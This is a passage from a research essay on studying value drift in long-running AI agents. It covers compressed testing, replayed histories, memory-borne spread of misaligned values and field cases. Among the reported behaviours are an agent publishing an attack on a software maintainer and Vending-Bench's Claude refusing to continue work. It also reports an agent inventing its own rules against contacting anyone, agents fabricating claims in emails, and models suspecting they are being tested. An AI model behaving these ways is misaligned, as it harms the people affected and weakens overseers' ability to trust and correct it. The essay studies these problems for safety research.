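| Tests | Value battery with reasoning on and off, skill check, coherence and distance $D$ |
| Planned end | 11 updates on the assigned work, then 2 on neutral work |

The 11 main updates train the agent on 2,112 replies over 132 steps. Kaplan's models went through 6,000 examples twice, so this agent gets a little more than a sixth as much training. Before the main study, researchers should train a few copies on 2,112 replies that all leave out the discrepancy. If even those copies hardly change, the updates are too small for a null result to mean much.

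Researchers should choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, in a pilot with neutral work. They can use the highest rate at which agents learn their users' layout preferences without losing skill. Choosing the rate that produced the most drift would bias the study toward finding drift.

Researchers should stop training an agent early if fewer than 17 of 20 copies pass the skill check at two tests in a row, if its answers become incoherent, or if $D$ exceeds twice the largest value in the neutral pilot. They should never stop training because of a change in the value score. They should keep testing agents whose training stopped early and include them in the analysis, since dropping them could remove the agents that the pressure affected most.

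The last two updates test whether the change survives more training after the pressure has ended. This is a harder test than whether it lasts into new sessions, which a change in the weights does automatically unless someone trains the model again. In both updates, users praise every agent for layout. If the speed-trained agents then disclose as much as the others again, they had mostly been following their latest feedback. If they still disclose less, including in the delivery plan, but still find every discrepancy when there is no deadline, forgetting is an unlikely explanation and value drift is a much better one.

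## Compressing months of deployment into laboratory time

The studies planned so far run for 110 sessions. An agent that works one session each weekday takes five months to complete that many, but an agent that works 20 sessions a day takes less than a week. Six months at 20 sessions a day comes to 182 × 20 = 3,640 sessions. If each lasts five minutes, running them back to back takes about 303 hours, or 12.6 days.

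More computers can't shorten the 12.6 days for a single agent, because each session depends on the notes from the one before. They do let a hundred agents finish in the same time, but the total cost rises with the number of agents. At the earlier illustrative price of $1 per session, six months costs $3,640 per agent, so two arms of 55 agents would cost about $400,000. Researchers therefore have reason to cut sessions as well as waiting time, although every way of doing so leaves something out.

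| Method | What it saves | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions back to back under a simulated clock | Time between sessions | Whatever happens in the gaps |
| Stronger or more frequent pressure | Uneventful sessions | Ordinary work that dilutes or corrects a lesson |
| Replay of a recorded history | All the work before the test | The agent's own part in making that history |
| An artificial memory store | All the work before the test | The selection that decides which notes survive |
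| A forecast from a short run | All the work after the run | Changes that start late |

### Running sessions back to back

Removing the gaps between sessions is the mildest form of compression, but a memory program may do important processing during them. Suppose it deletes notes after 30 days. In a real deployment, the store then holds notes from the latest 600 sessions. If all 3,640 sessions run in 12.6 days by the computer's clock, nothing expires, and the store ends up six times as large. A simulated clock avoids this by giving the memory program, the tools, the emails and the simulated users the same simulated date, and by starting nightly jobs on schedule. The simulated users also need to be told how long they have waited, since an owner who was angry on Friday may have calmed down by Monday.

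Compressing a deployment into less time makes the hosted model less likely to change during the experiment. At the rate of model changes that Chauvin and colleagues measured, a hosted model has about a 35 per cent chance of changing in six months, but only a 3 per cent chance in 12.6 days.

A laboratory could finish the whole run even faster, in about 15 hours, by splitting each day's work among 20 copies that merge their notes at night. But no session could use notes from earlier the same day, and the longest chain of sessions that build on one another would shrink from 3,640 to 182. This shortcut suits only products that run many copies on a shared memory.

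### A validity test from engineering

Manufacturers have the same problem with physical products. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years. The simplest solution is to use the product more often. One washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, 14 times the normal rate, the median falls to roughly 10 months, provided the bearing still survives the same number of loads. Running six months of sessions in 12.6 days is almost the same compression.

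Engineers call this proviso reciprocity, and it can fail in either direction. A toaster that never cools between uses builds up heat, which can change how many uses it survives. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, and some products deteriorate while idle. Compression is valid only if the mechanism of change stays the same.

To check whether a faster schedule is valid for agents, researchers can run the same tasks at two or more speeds and plot value scores against the number of sessions. Agents working at the normal rate complete 280 sessions in two weeks, while a group running them back to back finishes in about 23 hours. If an equivalence test shows that the curves agree, researchers can trust the faster schedule for changes that appear within 280 sessions. They still know little about the effects of slower processes, such as a monthly rewrite of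 the whole memory.

If the curves disagree, the faster runs may still be usable. Escobar and Meeker describe a rule of thumb for products whose life depends on how fast people use them:

$$AF = \left(\frac{r}{r_0}\right)^p$$

Here $r$ is the rate in the test, $r_0$ is the normal rate, and $AF$ is the factor by which the test really compresses time. With $p = 1$, reciprocity holds. Suppose agents working at 3.6 times the normal rate lose 10 points of disclosure after 900 sessions, and agents at 14.4 times the rate lose them after 1,190. Then

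$$p = 1 - \frac{\ln(1190/900)}{\ln 4} \approx 0.8$$

and the faster test compresses time by a factor of $14.4^{0.8} \approx 8.45$. Its 12.6 days stand for about 107 days of deployment, not 182. This estimate relies on the rule holding all the way down to the normal rate, and nobody has shown that it holds for agents. Escobar and Meeker warn that a curve can fit the available data very well and still give nonsense outside them.

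### Making each experience stronger

If one session in five pressures the bookkeeping agent to file on time, six months contain 728 such sessions. Running only those would take two and a half days, but the agent would never see an ordinary month or a query that proved useful.

Strong pressure can also bring in a process that hardly matters in normal use. Escobar and Meeker consider a product that fails through two chemical reactions, which heat speeds up by different amounts:

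$$D(t) = D_1\left(1 - e^{-R_1 A_1 t}\right) + D_2\left(1 - e^{-R_2 A_2 t}\right)$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the most that each reaction can contribute, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their normal rates, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the factors by which the test speeds them up. No single conversion from test time to real time is correct unless $A_1 = A_2$.

An agent could have the same problem. Suppose it slowly learns to value punctuality, and separately comes to suspect that clients this impatient are part of a test. Each process could eventually lower disclosure by 10 points, at a normal rate of 0.01 per day for the learning and 0.001 per day for the suspicion. Constant pressure speeds up the learning 5 times and the suspicion 25 times. After 20 days of testing, meant to represent 100 days of deployment, disclosure has fallen by 10.3 points. Over 100 days of real deployment it would fall by 7.3 points, 6.3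 of them from learning.

Researchers can check for this by running separate trials with pressure in one session out of 20, one out of five, and every session, then comparing scores after equal numbers of pressured sessions. If the scores differ, a stress test can still reveal a weakness, but it can't predict how soon the weakness would appear in deployment, or whether it would appear at all. Escobar and Meeker cite a case in which engineers made a costly effort to remove a fault that occurred only because of the test's high stress.

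### Replaying recorded sessions

In a replay, researchers load the record of a long session into a model's context, up to a chosen point, and test the model there without having it do the work. *ContextEcho* uses 57 long sessions, mostly software work, donated by 29 people. Its main comparison uses one session of 9,643 agent steps. The researchers cut off its record at 12 points, gave it to 23 models from ten organisations, and asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They asked each question on a separate copy of the record, which was then discarded.

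A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. Drift was the score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the score after the real session. This gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and near zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of all, at 1.20, and GPT-6 had almost none.

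The timing of the shift is more useful to a designer than its size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted by 0.68 after a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had not moved by step 5 but had shifted by the same amount at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. It did not reset when the program compacted the session, replacing earlier material with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03, within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers set for "no meaningful change". Thousands of further steps added little, so a short run would have been enough to detect most of the effect.

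Shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions shifted Sonnet 5's manner about as much as the correct history did, which suggests that the models were reacting to the kind of text in front of them. The size of the effect also depended on the judge, with five judge models giving average gaps from −0.12 to +0.17 for the same model. The results are good evidence that real coding work changes how some models talk, but no evidence that a value builds up with experience.

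The largest limitation is that all 23 models read the same record, produced by Claude. A GPT or Mistral model that starts to sound less formal may be copying Claude's manner, and the study did not test how the 23 models drift in their own sessions. A replay also removes feedback, because the user in the record responded to the original agent, so the tested model's choices do not affect what it reads next.

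### Histories that other models made

An inherited history can make a model fail in ways it would not on its own. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reused the simulated share portfolio of Arike and colleagues, in which messages urge an agent to abandon its assigned goal. When they started without an inherited history, newer models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the goal for 30 steps with only minor lapses, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not.

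After GPT-4o-mini had drifted over 30 steps, the researchers then had the newer models take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but often failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably. In a harder variant, GPT-4o-mini first pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The others spent new money correctly but kept shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought for the temporary goal.

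These models inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, so part of the result is a failure to correct existing holdings. The inherited history in the first takeover experiment also came from a single GPT-4o-mini run. Ten random seeds show how the newer models' responses to that history vary, but not how they would respond to other histories. The effect also depends heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered from an inherited history, and only Qwen showed notable drift after a takeover under pressure.

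Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the system prompt to demand low emissions instead. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A model's own history can therefore make it continue pursuing an old goal, although in this experiment the researchers had assigned that goal.

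*Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, a post on tests of this kind, treats a replayed bad history as an upper bound on how far misbehaviour can spread between agents. The bound fails if the model can tell that the history is not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted replies that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games from a model that always chose indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on the method, and never mistook a genuine reply for an inserted one. It often reverted to its usual preference without mentioning the insertion, so searching the transcript for objections would miss many of these cases.

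Opus 4.5 denied writing transcripts of serious misbehaviour 88 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues had no examples of such behaviour by the model for comparison, so it may have denied authorship because of the misbehaviour rather than because it recognised another writer. With other transcripts, it judged authorship partly from hidden formatting tags that the test software had left behind. A replay study should remove such tags and include a control in which each agent reloads its own history. If agents behave differently after reloading than after working straight through, the replay is affecting the result.

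A second control helps distinguish continuing an inherited habit from obeying an instruction. The RogueHandoff test in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a model the same harmful objective either as a direct request or as half-finished work, with the same tools and starting conditions. The bookkeeping agent could likewise receive either an order to ignore small gaps or a ledger in which a predecessor had been ignoring them.

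The continuation also has to be long enough to catch delayed failures. *OpenART* (2026) analyses 10,000 runs in which an agent read altered material and later did something unsafe. The median delay was 37 actions, and in a quarter of the runs it was more than 66. A test that stopped ten actions after the handover would have missed most of these failures.

### Artificial memory and the spread of values

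Planted notes work well as a sensitivity test, but starting an agent with six months' worth of them would not reproduce six months of deployment. The earlier objection from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research applies here. If a laboratory writes 3,000 plausible notes in an afternoon, they have not gone through the selection that real notes go through, and none of them influenced the session that produced the next note.

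The selection matters because some values may spread more easily than others. Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing lasting, but once in a while it leaves a prominent note urging future instances to care more. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to pass it on, unlike one that just prefers tidy spreadsheets. A disposition that was rare at release could therefore become common through a shared memory without any instance planning the whole process.

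Suppose one session in 1,000 produces such a note. A test of 100 sessions has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing one, while a test of 3,640 sessions has a 97 per cent chance. How far the note spreads depends on how many new notes each note leads to before it drops out of use. If the average is 1.2, one note has about 38 descendants in the twentieth generation, but if the average is 0.8, the line almost certainly dies out.

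Researchers can measure that average without simulating six months. They can place one such note in each of 100 memory stores filled by ordinary work, run the agents for a few dozen sessions, and count the later notes that repeat or extend it. The control would be an equally prominent note about spreadsheet layout. Mallen similarly suggests asking the released AI to help write test memories that contain misaligned ideas, since it has no reason yet to protect those ideas.

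In 2025, he described the risk as speculative and said there were no clear concrete examples. In a later Redwood Research essay, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he calls this spread the most plausible near-term route to consistently and adversarially misaligned AI, though still quite unlikely for current systems. He also lists channels that a memory test would miss, including shared code and public websites, and cites the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

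Researchers can test an artificial memory store in the same way as a faster clock. They let one group of agents build up 500 notes through work, give another group 500 artificial notes, and run both for the next 200 sessions. If the groups' value scores match at the start but later diverge, the artificial notes look right but lead to different behaviour.

### Forecasting from a short run

The method that needs the fewest sessions is to measure a trend early and extrapolate it. Under the noise assumed earlier, testing an arm of 49 agents twelve times over 110 sessions estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.15 points per ten sessions. Over 3,640 sessions, the standard error grows to about 55 points, so the forecast would be useless even if the trend were a straight line.

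Pacchiardi and colleagues propose learning to forecast from many complete histories. Their "trajectory elicitation sandboxes" run copies of a system through long, controlled series of sessions. Evaluators can fix the inputs in advance, let simulated users react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. Fixed inputs make comparisons easy, but the other two options let the system's behaviour affect its later inputs, which a replay does not. The sandbox periodically pauses learning and measures the system's behavioural profile.

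Researchers then use the results to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts the profile $b_{s,t+h}$, $h$ turns ahead, from the system's current state $z_{s,t}$ and its expected inputs. For the bookkeeping agent, a monitor might read the store at session 500 and estimate the chance that disclosure will fall below 60 per cent by session 1,000. Researchers should test the monitor on agents whose histories were not in its training data, and check, for example, that events it gives a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time.

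Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that more data may not remove. One is sensitivity to small differences, as in weather forecasting. If a gap between two nearly identical agents grows as

$$\delta_n = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda n}$$

and doubles every 50 sessions, a difference of 0.1 points becomes 10 points after about 330 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 170 sessions. A laboratory can look for this by changing one harmless word in one note, running both versions on the same tasks, and comparing their separation with that of pairs that started exactly alike.

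The other obstacle is that a system may have several end states, called attractors. One bookkeeping agent might settle into querying everything and another into querying nothing, because of what happened in their first week. If 2 per cent of histories lead to a bad end state, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of 50 sandbox runs will reach it. A single diverging pair or new end state proves that the corresponding obstacle exists, but it can't be ruled out by any number of runs that show neither.

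Nobody yet knows how serious these obstacles are for real agents, and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing this on today's systems. They also suggest designs that are easier to forecast. An update rule can make differences shrink, as in the earlier process that kept 90 per cent of each departure. A developer can also limit how much experience an agent accumulates between tests, or have the program pause or undo learning when forecasts become unreliable. Each of these measures could also make the agent learn less from its work.

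### A staged study

A laboratory can combine these methods for less than half the cost of running 110 agents for six simulated months. It first runs 96 agents praised for speed through the same 280 sessions, 48 at the normal rate and 48 with the sessions back to back, for $26,880. This sample is large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.6 standard deviations between the two schedules. Twenty of the back-to-back agents then continue to session 3,640, which adds $67,200, and 20 agents praised for layout do the same full run for $72,800. The total is about $167,000, and all the runs finish within two weeks.

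Researchers can fit a forecast to half of the full-length histories and test it on the other half. With 20 agents per arm, the study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more at six months, so detecting a smaller difference would still require more agents with full-length histories.

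## What long-running agents outside the laboratory have shown

Some agents have already worked for months in projects that tested whether they could run a shop, raise money or fix software. Some of what happened looks like value drift, although the projects weren't designed to study it. The table covers the best-known cases.

| Deployment | Length | Model and memory | Model replaced? | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
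| Vending-Bench | Up to 222 simulated days per run | Nine models; the latest 30,000 tokens, a scratchpad and two databases | No | Messages, tool use, sales and money |
| Project Vend | A month in 2025, then a second phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Sonnet 4 and 4.5; a notes tool | Yes | Business results and selected conversations |
| AI Village | Every weekday since April 2025 | One agent per model; each writes its own memory | No; new models join as new agents | Chat, actions, reasoning and memory |
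| MJ Rathbun | At least six days in 2026 | Several models; files the agent could edit | Yes, repeatedly | Public posts and code, but no file history |

### Agents that ran a shop

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens over 5 to 10 hours. Each model had five runs.

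Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing. The agent treated an order as delivered because the expected delivery date had come, and tried to stock products that weren't there yet. It wrote that the business had failed and was closing. When the daily fee continued, it reported a financial cybercrime to the FBI. It then refused to go on working, and eventually wrote that the business was impossible under the laws of physics.

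The episode began when the agent wrongly believed it had closed the business. Someone who really had closed a business might well report further charges, so the email to the FBI doesn't show that the agent's values had changed. The later messages show a loss of coherence. The program kept sending the same instruction to continue, and the agent may have been imitating its own increasingly strange replies.

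A run by Gemini 2.0 Flash supports this reading. The agent also believed it had failed, and it did no useful work for hundreds of messages. Then it realised from the date on a delivery email that the goods had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales. Correcting the belief was enough to restore the behaviour, at least in this run.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full context window caused the failures. Across the nine models, the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the day the context filled up. Nine points are too few to settle this, since the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The stronger evidence is that Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full. Sonnet also wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read it back, so a researcher who counted notes would overestimate how much experience could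 affect its later choices.

*AutoVend* (2026) describes the successors to this test. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, its Arena version has several agents compete, and other benchmarks simulate online shops or a supermarket. These tests score agents mainly on money, which makes them weak tests of values, because an agent can raise its profit by buying more cleverly or by misleading its suppliers.

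In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Al-Sibai, the experiment lasted a month. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that the model was told to make a profit and could keep notes, search the web and talk to customers on Slack.

An AI agent running a shop at Anthropic lost money. Anthropic reports that employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The agent either believed this claim or was playing a role. The discounts could reflect a preference for pleasing customers over making money, but the agent may have had that preference from the start. To call the preference drift, researchers would have to show that the agent gave smaller discounts to equally persistent customers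 in its first week.

In the second phase, The Decoder reports, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the organisers had introduced a newer model, new instructions, new tools and new roles at the same time, including an AI "CEO" that supervised the shopkeeper. The sales records alone therefore cannot show whether experience made the agent stricter.

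### Months of memory in the AI Village

The AI Village, run by the charity AI Digest, is much better suited to studying drift because each agent keeps the same model and carries its memory from one goal to the next. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has a computer, an email account and access to a group chat. The organisers usually set a new goal each week. After every 40 actions, the program prompts the agent to add to its memory and then starts a new session. If the memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it.

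Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025. By late November 2026, AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* listed 2,038 active hours and 358,414 computer actions. If the agent updated its memory once every 40 actions, it would have made about 9,000 updates, more than twice the number of sessions in the six-month run planned earlier.

Its best-known episode developed over many months. In 2025, the agent spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help, but it had only been clicking in the wrong places. The organisers fixed its computer and talked to it. Pillay (2026) describes it as "paranoid" during a chess tournament that December. By the following June, it was writing a manifesto about an adversary that it believed was sabotaging its computer.

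On 22 June 2026, the organisers asked all the other agents to help Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) recounts how the agents persuaded it to test its network connection before changing the firewall. The connection worked, and a trial software installation ran without errors. Gemini formally retracted its theory that day. A week later, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the correction was still in its memory and it was accepting assigned goals again, though it now described every difficulty as a bug. By November, AI Digest reported that the retraction had not lasted long and that Gemini still blamed its tools before checking.

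A changed belief explains most of the agent's lapse and recovery. It had neglected its goals because it thought an enemy was blocking them, and it returned to them once network tests gave it evidence against that. However, on the day it recovered, the agent also had a new goal and the attention of every other agent, so the tests may not have been the only cause.

The habit of blaming the environment came back, and memory may have little to do with that. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes a similar suspicion in Gemini 3 Pro, a separate agent, so the tendency may come from how Google trains its models. Other agents also blamed their software too readily. During a debating goal in September 2025, they reported many bugs, 48 per cent of which could not be reproduced, according to AI Digest.

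The AI Village organisers wrote in August 2026 that despair had pushed Gemini 2.5 Pro into misalignment. They had been more careful in their review of 2025, where they asked whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the same pattern or whether the pattern depended on what this copy had stored. That question can't be answered with only one copy.

Luna, an agent running on a GPT-5.6 model, is a more likely example of a change in values. In August 2026, the AI Village organisers reported that Luna had filled its memory with its own rules against bothering or messaging anyone, although its goal at the time was to contact other AI agents. The rules were stricter than anything in its prompt. Luna seems to have come to put restraint ahead of its assigned work.

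At least two other explanations are possible. Other GPT-5.6 agents showed the same trend, which suggests that the model already had this tendency. The organisers had also told agents not to send people unsolicited messages, so Luna may have interpreted this instruction too broadly, as Liang and colleagues' agents did with their users' requests. Researchers could give a copy of Luna an unrelated job that requires interrupting a colleague to report an error, and compare it with a copy that has an empty memory.

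### Agents with an editable self-description

OpenClaw is open-source software for running a persistent agent on one's own computer. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how plain text files determine the agent's behaviour. SOUL.md contains its personality and values, MEMORY.md holds information it saves for later, and other files contain daily logs and working rules. The agent can edit all of them. The program also wakes it about every half hour, so it can act when nobody has written to it.

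In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, the agent published a roughly 1,100-word attack on him. The agent later apologised. Its anonymous operator then published the agent's SOUL.md file, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down.

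The attack fits those instructions, so it matters who wrote them. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an agent. If the agent acted alone, it may have been playing a role the operator gave it by writing the combative lines. The agent may instead have added those lines itself, since the default wording encourages it to edit the file as it learns who it is, and Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

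The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared, and had also switched the agent between models from several companies. A dated history of that file would have largely settled the matter. Even so, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites the case as documented "personality drift", which is more than Shambaugh claims.

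That study has a better design than most field deployments. It ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and each experiment varied only the personality file, the model or the working rules. To prevent drift, the agents were not allowed to edit SOUL.md. A study of drift could use the same design but let half of the agents edit the file.

Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents edit their own files while reading Moltbook. The more capable models often rewrote SOUL.md in response to posts, and MiniMax-M2.1 did so especially often, while weaker models did not edit it. Agents whose original file put more weight on safety made far fewer changes. Liu and colleagues interpret the rewriting as susceptibility to value drift, but an edit may not change any of an agent's decisions. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the file for tone and humour as well as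 boundaries, so some edits may concern only the agent's manner.

Agents across Moltbook seem to have changed little. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compared the meaning of agents' posts over time and found modest shifts in no common direction. The most active agents shifted least, perhaps because having more posts made their measurements less noisy. The shifts look more like random variation than a common influence, but a change in the topic of posts doesn't show a change in values. Shambaugh cites an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity.

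### Why these cases do not establish value drift

The Village comes closest to having a comparison agent. For four months, the organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different agent program and noticed no major difference in competence. But the two copies built up separate memories, neither was frozen, and nobody tested their values, so the comparison can't show whether experience changed either one.

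The organisers also changed the Village while the agents were running. They doubled the working day from two hours to four, let the public write in the chat until August 2025, and later required agents to get approval before contacting people. They gave the Gemini agents extra instructions about clicking, and they still send up to four steering messages a week. An agent that sends fewer emails in 2026 than in 2025 may be following the new rules.

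Observers also pick out striking episodes after they happen. Suppose an agent whose values never change has a 1 per cent chance each week of doing something that seems to reflect a new value. Over a year, or 1,404 agent-weeks, 27 such agents would produce about 14 of these episodes. Observers would probably write about those and say little about the other 1,390 weeks.

A systematic search is more reliable. The AI Village organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 (about 0.06 per cent) in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so. Splitting such a count by agent and month could show a trend, if the agents had similar chances to fabricate information each month.

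Removing agents can bias the record too. The organisers retired o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information, so the agents with the longest histories were selected partly for causing less trouble.

### What real deployments add

Real people respond in ways that a script rarely captures. Anthropic's employees haggled with the shopkeeper for fun. In late 2025, Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails, most containing invented claims about charity partnerships or a game's success. When the agents sent thank-you messages as an act of kindness, some recipients considered them spam. A simulated user instructed to be grateful would have taught the agents that such messages were welcome.

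Outside the laboratory, the consequences of an agent's actions also persist. The attack on Shambaugh stayed online after the agent apologised, and the agent could go on to read other people's reactions. In laboratory studies, researchers usually reset the environment between runs.

Long-running agents outside the laboratory may be most useful for revealing experiences that researchers would not think to design. Researchers would be unlikely to test, for example, whether months of misclicking could lead an agent to write a manifesto. Now that they have seen it happen, they can try to reproduce it by giving 50 fresh agents a computer with an unreliable button.

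A live laboratory can provide some of this with less risk to the public. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave agents persistent memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then had 20 AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so they probably treated the agents more harshly than ordinary users would.

### Making the next deployment usable as a study

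*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) offers a useful division for record-keeping. It describes the part of an agent that persists as

$$\mathcal{P}_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)$$

where $I_t$ is the agent's description of its identity, $M_t$ its private memory and $B_t$ its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model and the program that runs it are separate, because an operator can replace them. Organisers should record the version of every part at the start of each session, along with who or what changed it.

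| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Exact model, program version and settings | Whether the model changed, as in Project Vend |
| Every version of the memory and self-description, with the author of each edit | Whether MJ Rathbun wrote its own combative lines |
| Which notes entered the context, as well as which ones the agent wrote | Whether a note could have affected a decision |
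| All incoming messages, tool errors and ratings | What experience came before a change |
| Every human intervention, including private messages and repairs | Whether people caused or reversed the change |
| The final state of each retired agent, and the reason for retiring it | Whether removals bias the results |

*Springdrift* (2026) describes a persistent agent that ran for 23 days and kept logs from which investigators could reconstruct its decisions. This shows that such logging is practical. The agent should not be able to alter these records.

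Researchers can't use logs to replay a run exactly, though. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) fixed every variable under the researchers' control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice. Researchers should replay an important decision perhaps 20 times and report how often the agent makes the same choice. The software also changed rapidly during that study, so researchers need to archive its code.

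Ng and colleagues point out that observing agents only when they choose to revise themselves would bias the results, so tests have to follow a schedule. Organisers could give the value tests to disposable copies of each agent on the first working day of every month. They should also read a random sample of ordinary sessions so that quiet weeks are represented.

The test battery should include the agent's own weak points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one task could give each copy a computer with a minor fault, and another could give it a working computer with a confusing menu. The score would be how often the copy checks before it blames sabotage. The habit isn't drift if the released model does equally badly with an empty memory.

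When studying value drift, an agent's behaviour matters more than what its memory contains. In May 2026, the Village agents spent a day redesigning their memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had twice sent duplicate feedback despite having a note that should have prevented it. The agent concluded that having a rule in memory does not ensure that it will be followed.

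Periodic testing would be cheap compared with running the deployment. At the illustrative prices used earlier, testing one agent with 200 forced choices and 20 runs of one job costs $22. Testing 15 agents each month would cost $330, about 3 per cent of the roughly $10,000 a month that Binksmith gives as the cost of running the Village in June 2026.

Comparison agents cost more, but organisers could start with five copies of one model in the same job. A frozen twin, kept as the agent was at release, can't send a second real email to the same person, so it would receive copies of the incoming messages and draft replies that nobody sends. Its drafts would show how the agent would have handled each message if it hadn't changed since release, although the twin would never see the results of its own choices.

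Researchers may be able to run some of these tests on past versions of an agent. AI Digest has released more than a year of Village transcripts and offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing them. If the data contain an agent's memory at each date, researchers could load twelve monthly versions of that memory into fresh copies of the same model and give every copy the battery in one week, as long as the developer has not yet withdrawn the model.

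## Tracing a change to its cause and testing whether it can be undone

Once an agent's score has changed, researchers can experiment on copies of the agent. If they have saved its instructions, memory and weights, they can swap, remove or restore each part and see which of these steps brings back its earlier choices.

### Checking that something changed

An agent that stands out in a large study may only have had an unlucky test. If none of 55 agents had changed, and the difference between two tests of an unchanged agent had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the largest apparent fall would still average about 13 points. Researchers should therefore retest the saved agent with new dilemmas before they look for a cause. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* takes a similar precaution when measuring skill, testing copies of an agent's memory at six checkpoints on tasks the agent did not learn from.

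Software faults can also look like a change in the agent. In *SEAGym* (2026), a self-updating agent seemed to collapse because an update had broken how its program ordered messages. After a repair, the agent solved 10 of 20 current tasks instead of 1. A bookkeeping agent might stop asking about discrepancies because its email tool returns errors.

### Moving memory between agents

A transplant puts the changed agent's memory into a copy of the released agent, and the released agent's memory into a copy of the changed one. Transplants are most useful when several parts of the agent have changed. For an agent with updated weights, the percentage of dilemmas in which it chooses disclosure might be:

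| | Released memory | Current memory |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | 80% | 70% |
| Current weights | 76% | 58% |

Here the memory alone lowers disclosure by 10 points and the weights alone by 4, but together they lower it by 22. Restoring the memory first would recover 18 points, and restoring the weights first would recover 12, so the apparent importance of each part depends on which is restored first.

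In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) transplanted notes in both directions between ordinary agents and an authoritarian one. Their 50 agents, each with a fixed character description and self-written notes, talked on simulated social platforms. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian description and gave its notes to 20 ordinary agents, which kept their own descriptions. They then measured how far each agent's answers on a 40-task personality battery were from the population average. The distance was 0.19 for ordinary agents, 0.90 for the authoritarian agent and 0.60 for the recipients, so the notes closed about 59 per cent of the gap between ordinary and authoritarian agents. Giving the authoritarian agent ordinary notes moved it 47 per cent of the way back.

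All 20 pairs used the same donor agent, which had been authoritarian from the start. The experiment shows that notes can transfer a character from one agent to another, but no agent's values had drifted.

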